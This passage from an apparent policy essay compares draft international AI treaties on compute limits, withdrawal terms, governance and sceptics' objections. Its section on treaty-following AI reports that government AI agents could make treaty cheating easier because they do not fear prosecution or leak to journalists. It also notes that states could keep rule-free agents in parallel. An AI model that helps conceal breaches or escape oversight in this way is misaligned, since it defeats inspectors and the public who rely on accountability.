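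Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence that progress has sped up, in three of the four measures it examined. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure, so drafters may not know how far AI could advance during a notice period. All this evidence comes from companies racing without a treaty, whereas a state leaving after years of restrictions would first have to rebuild its research teams.

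A longer notice period does not solve the problem by itself. Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan's navy had nearly finished designing the Yamato, a battleship almost twice that size, by the time the treaty ended.

MIRI's draft sets no deadline within the 12-month withdrawal period for removing the chips. Drafters could require the withdrawing state to switch off its largest data centres within days of giving notice, with inspectors present, and use the rest of the year to remove the chips. They could also let the other parties suspend their own limits as soon as that state refused to comply. Otherwise, the remaining parties would have to keep to their limits while the withdrawing state caught up or pulled ahead.

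### AI agents that follow a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building a treaty's rules into AI systems. Governments will increasingly use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for work such as logistics, intelligence and military planning. The agents would obey their government except when an order would break a particular treaty. For example, an agent could refuse an official's order to help with a cyberattack that the treaty forbids.

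This could make promises more credible with fewer intrusive inspections. The article argues that without such rules, agents would make cheating easier than it is with human staff, because agents do not fear prosecution and are less likely to tell a journalist. A government could also blame an agent for a breach it had secretly wanted.

The proposal does much less to constrain states outside the treaty. A non-party would have no reason to use such agents, and a state that left could retrain or replace its own. Even a party could keep a second set of agents without the rules, so inspectors would still have to check which ones it used. Developers also cannot yet make AI reliably obey any fixed set of rules. The article's most promising idea for non-parties, which it mentions only in passing, is that middle-sized powers could require AI agents to meet certain standards before being sold in their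 markets. Macron has suggested something similar for the Paris Call.

### Two governments or all of them?

MIRI's draft starts with the United States and China and invites other states to join later. The companion version on the book's website is a universal treaty with a new agency. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal, is open to every state but has fewer enforcement provisions.

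| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Oversight starts at | 10^22 | 10^22 | 10^21 |
| Who decides | The US and China, by consensus | A council of 15, mostly by majority, and a conference of all parties | Yearly conferences, and an agency still to be negotiated |
| Chips for non-parties | Normally refused | Normally refused | No rule |
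| Force against non-parties | Last resort | Last resort | No rule |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice; must give up chips | 12 months' notice; must give up chips | 6 months' notice; may keep chips |

Miotti's treaty would be the easiest to leave and would do the least about non-parties, though parties would report suspected projects to the Security Council. It would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. Two small countries with no AI industry could therefore bring it into force, and a country with a large AI industry that then joined would be bound while its rivals were not. A higher threshold would reduce this risk. The treaty would also ban parties from possessing or using any system above the limit, including those that companies already sell, so joining today would mean giving up much more than it would have in 2023.

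An agreement between two governments should be easier to negotiate than a universal one, and treaties negotiated in smaller forums have tended to do better. It would also cover the countries that initially matter most. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they would have perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up.

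MIRI suggests that the two governments could start with warning channels and notice of large training runs, then test inspections, and only then agree on limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the proposed warning channels. The plan fits Trump's apparent willingness to deal with China but not with a global body.

Other countries would have good reasons to refuse the terms, though. Under MIRI's draft, a French or Indian company could not do a medium-sized training run without approval from American and Chinese inspectors. The Executive Council could amend the agreement for every party without asking those outside the Council. Amendments to the NPT bind only the states that ratify them, and India still rejected that treaty as unfair.

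An agreement run by two governments also depends heavily on both of them staying. The Executive Council's members pay the whole regular budget, so if the United States left, China would be the Council's only member and the only government obliged to pay. WHO had to cut more than a fifth of its planned base budget after losing a member that paid a much smaller share.

The universal version spreads the costs across all parties and gives ten of the council's fifteen seats to elected members and the other five to the permanent members of the Security Council. It could formally continue without one great power. But a majority of the council could order an inspection of an American or Chinese site on 24 hours' notice, and neither government shows any sign of accepting that.

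It is probably best to begin with the two powers and bring in the chip-supplying countries soon afterwards. The suppliers would vote on amendments and pay a share of the costs. They have more to offer than most later members, and the treaty could not deny chips to anyone without their cooperation.

### The sceptics' case

McBride and Thierer's warnings about cheating and verification apply to MIRI's draft as much as to any other. They also argue that countries cannot agree on what safe AI is, since even people within one country disagree about it. That is a good objection to a treaty that relies on words like "fair" and "aligned", but a weaker one to a limit on arithmetic operations, which inspectors can check without resolving disagreements about values.

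They also worry about free speech, and the draft is vulnerable on this point because it would restrict publishing and teaching as well as laboratory work. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such secrecy is constitutional. American courts might strike down a ban on publishing AI research, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The United States could therefore ratify the treaty in good faith and then be unable to carry out part of it.

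A treaty could also strengthen repressive governments. McBride and Thierer say that Russia and China have used international talks to promote authoritarian rules for the internet. MIRI's draft would have governments track AI researchers and gather chips where officials could monitor them. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They would limit the risk of repression with narrow legal powers and protection for whistleblowers, including asylum abroad. Those safeguards would be more effective in countries with independent courts than in China.

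The draft treaty would also mean doing without better AI, which McBride and Thierer expect to improve medicine, science and defence. It allows exceptions for medical systems and self-driving cars, but its limits would still rule out most new general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead and that industry would be hurt, but they think this is worth it to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction.

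Much of the disagreement is about that number. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero has little reason to accept these burdens, however well the treaty works. But even someone who puts it at 10% should ask how much of the risk the treaty would remove, because a treaty that slowed only honest governments could make things worse. The sceptics' case is strongest for research, since a few people with ordinary computers can make progress that no inspector would notice. It is less convincing for the largest training runs, which are much harder to hide.
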